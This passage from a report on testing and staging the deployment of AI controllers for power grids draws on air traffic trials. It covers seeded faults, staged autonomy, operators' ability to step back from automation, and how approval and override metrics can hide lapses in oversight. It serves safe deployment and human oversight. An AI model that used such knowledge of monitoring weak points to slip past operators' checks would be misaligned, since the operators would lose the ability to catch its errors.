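The safety grades revealed problems that a count of violations would have missed. Neither agent let aircraft come closer than the rules allow, so both would have had a perfect result on that count. But NATS teaches controllers to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no more. The assessor found one unsafe instruction from Hawk and six cases in which it had not ensured separation. A grid controller could fail in the same way by keeping every line within its limit while leaving the grid unable to survive the next equipment failure.

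CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with Richard Cannon of NATS in the air traffic industry's magazine, gives one reason for the first failures. The developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, which weakened its long-term planning. Cannon blames processing power rather than the agent's method. A company buying a controller should therefore test the version that will run in the control room, at the speed it will run there.

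Expert grading depends on the experts agreeing. To check this, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, some performed by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and they agreed about as much when grading agents as when grading people. That is enough to show that the grades are meaningful, but a company shouldn't base a decision on one instructor's grade.

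The people in these trials examined the agents rather than supervising them. A pass would show that an agent has mastered the basics, but not whether a controller would notice its mistakes. The project already has much of what it needs to test this. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes its simulator, in which qualified controllers can watch an agent, question it, intervene and replay the run. Hawk's seven safety failures would make excellent seeded faults, because an agent actually made them and they broke no rule that would set off an alarm.

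### Tests with grid operators

AI4REALNET has the broadest plan, with 62 measures and 12 scenarios. Its *Evaluation and test protocols* organises the work into two validation campaigns. According to CORDIS, software will simulate cyberattacks and failures, and the measures include how well a system recovers from them. The human measures cover trust, usability, collaboration, workload and user experience. A company would want to know all of these, but they don't show how often operators catch the AI's mistakes.

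In May 2026 CORDIS listed the protocol among the project's outputs but gave no results from either campaign. CODA, the air traffic project that shifts tasks between a controller and an assistant, has finished its validation. It reports that workload, stress and fatigue improved and that controllers gave positive feedback on their awareness of the situation. Those findings matter for staffing, but in Willems and Truitt's experiment controllers' own ratings were a poor measure of their awareness.

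An older American study, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), came closer to the right comparison, though with only one participant. An expert solved seven problems on a simulated grid in a replica control room at a national laboratory, with and without recommendations from a neural network. The researchers recorded how long each solution took, how much it changed the grid and which limits it still broke. They also tracked the expert's heart rate for signs of mental effort and asked about trust after each trial.

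The participant was slower with the tool in four of the seven scenarios. In five, the participant trusted it less than the written procedures on every scale, with good reason. The tool often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and the participant always managed without it. The tool also identified equipment by number, while operators use the names of substations, so someone had to translate each recommendation.

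When the simulated grid lost a transformer, the participant still distrusted the tool and took about twice as long with it as without it, but solved the problem with about half as much change to the grid. Memory may explain part of the improvement, since the participant had already solved the same problem without the tool. In another scenario, the participant remembered the answer by the third attempt.

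A different scenario shows why testers should record what the operator finally does, not just whether the operator accepts the advice. With the tool available, the participant found a remedy in the simulator that removed every violation. But on the screen that represented the real grid, the participant skipped one switching step, confident it was unnecessary, and some violations remained.

Wenskovitch and colleagues were trying out a method with one participant, which is too few to establish an average effect. Their tool was an early prototype that handled only one grid with a fixed layout, so its weaknesses don't tell us how current controllers perform. They also didn't deliberately introduce any faults. None of these programmes has reported how often operators catch an AI's mistakes in time, so a company that wants this number will have to measure it.

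### Releasing the controller in stages

Even a good simulator leaves things out, so a company should give a controller authority gradually. It can do this separately for each function, such as scheduling batteries or switching lines. The thresholds below are examples.

| Stage | What the controller may do | Test to pass before this stage | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Make plans from live data that operators don't see | The controller passes simulator tests on its own | It makes harmful plans that engineers can't explain |
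| Advice | Show its plans to operators | 3,000 plans in shadow running without a harmful error | Operators do worse with the advice than without it |
| Approval | Act after an operator consents | Operators catch at least 95% of dangerous seeded faults and answer in time under storm conditions | An operator approves a dangerous plan, or consent often comes too late |
| Monitoring or director-style control | Take actions that an operator can undo | Operators halt and reverse seeded errors in time | Operators miss errors in an unannounced test or a real event |
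| Command | Act within narrow limits | The limits and independent protection contain every seeded error without an operator's help | The controller breaks a limit or meets conditions outside its tests |

NATS and its partners have planned something like the first stage. Aerospace America reports that they intended to feed an AI agent real-time aircraft information in 2026. Shadow running is safe because nobody acts on the plans, but this also means that engineers can't observe the plans' consequences. They have to simulate what would have happened under each plan and compare it with what the operators did.

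A run of 3,000 plans without a harmful error gives 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than 0.1% of plans. At 50 plans a day, this takes two months, but a two-month trial in summer won't test performance during an ice storm. Showing that fewer than one plan in 100,000 would cause a blackout takes about 300,000 plans, or more than 16 years. No company will wait that long, so the later stages have to rely more on tested limits and independent protection than on a clean record.

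Each change of mode changes the operators' task, so it calls for a new test with them. An operator who catches 95% of bad plans when approval is required may catch far fewer when the controller can act without it. Some functions should never reach the later stages. Opening a major line, for example, may always need an operator's approval.

Human air traffic controllers already extend trust in stages. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two UK operations rooms and found that controllers used shortcuts with colleagues they knew well, but worked more formally and made their intentions more explicit with someone newly qualified. The qualification established a baseline of trust, and further trust came with experience.

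Giving the controller more autonomy should require a review, but the operator on shift should be able to reduce its autonomy at once without asking. The company has to make sure that this is workable. Suppose a controller in monitoring mode takes 40 actions an hour, and checking one properly takes a minute. Returning to approval mode would occupy the operator for 40 minutes of every hour. In a storm with 80 actions an hour, the checks would take 80 minutes, so the operator would end up approving actions without checking them properly. The company would need a second operator, or a way to withdraw only the function that has gone wrong.

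Stepping back from automation also requires operators who can still do the work. UK air traffic controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified, and Procter and Rouncefield cite this rule when they warn about purely supervisory jobs. A grid company could set a similar minimum and refuse to expand an automated controller's authority if that would leave operators with too few hours to meet it.

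### What to record and how it can mislead

Once the controller is in service, the company needs enough information to reconstruct any decision:

- the controller's version, the readings it used and the plan it showed
- when the plan appeared, the last time to decide, and when the operator responded
- what the operator did, and the reason
- what happened next, with a simulation of the original plan if the operator overrode it
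- each crew's first attempt in manual drills

Operators can also rate the AI's suggestions themselves. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a control-room assistant for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partly correct or incorrect in the alert panel. This takes little time, but an operator who approves a bad plan will probably also mark it "correct". Engineers should therefore check a random sample of approved plans, as well as the ones operators reject.

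Approvals within a few seconds are the most obvious warning sign. If the typical time falls from 40 seconds to 4, operators may have stopped reading the plans, or they may be recognising at a glance a standard remedy they studied before the shift. Comparing approval times for simple and complicated plans helps to distinguish the two, because operators who read the plans should take longer over five unfamiliar switching actions than over one familiar one. A long delay doesn't prove careful checking, since the operator may have been on the phone.

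A better controller gives operators fewer errors to correct, but it doesn't by itself stop them from rejecting correct plans. With the better controller in the earlier worked example, operators would still override about 10 decisions in 1,000, and nearly all of those decisions would be correct. If overrides fall to zero, managers may credit the controller alone and miss the change in operators' behaviour. Operators may have learned to recognise good plans, or they may have stopped checking. The override count is the same in both cases, so managers can tell which has happened only by seeding faults.

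Overrides without a recorded reason may mean that operators distrust the controller or don't understand what it is doing. They may also mean that a station manager phoned with urgent news and the operator had no time to type. If most come from one operator, the company should talk to that person. If they come from many operators but concern one substation, the controller may have a wrong model of it. When a reason is compulsory, operators tend to enter a stock phrase such as "operator judgement", so it is better to ask them after the event, when they can look at a replay.

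Operators may take longer to complete manual drills because their skills have faded, but a harder scenario, an updated simulator or new crew members can also slow them down. The company should therefore compare results on matched scenarios from before and after it introduced the controller. It should also count errors, because accuracy tends to fade sooner than speed, so steady times don't prove that operators have kept their skills.

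These figures are useful only while nobody has a reason to manipulate them. If managers set a minimum of 20 seconds for each approval, some operators will wait 20 seconds and then click. When a figure looks worrying, managers will learn more from a few unannounced seeded faults and a conversation with the crew than from setting a target.
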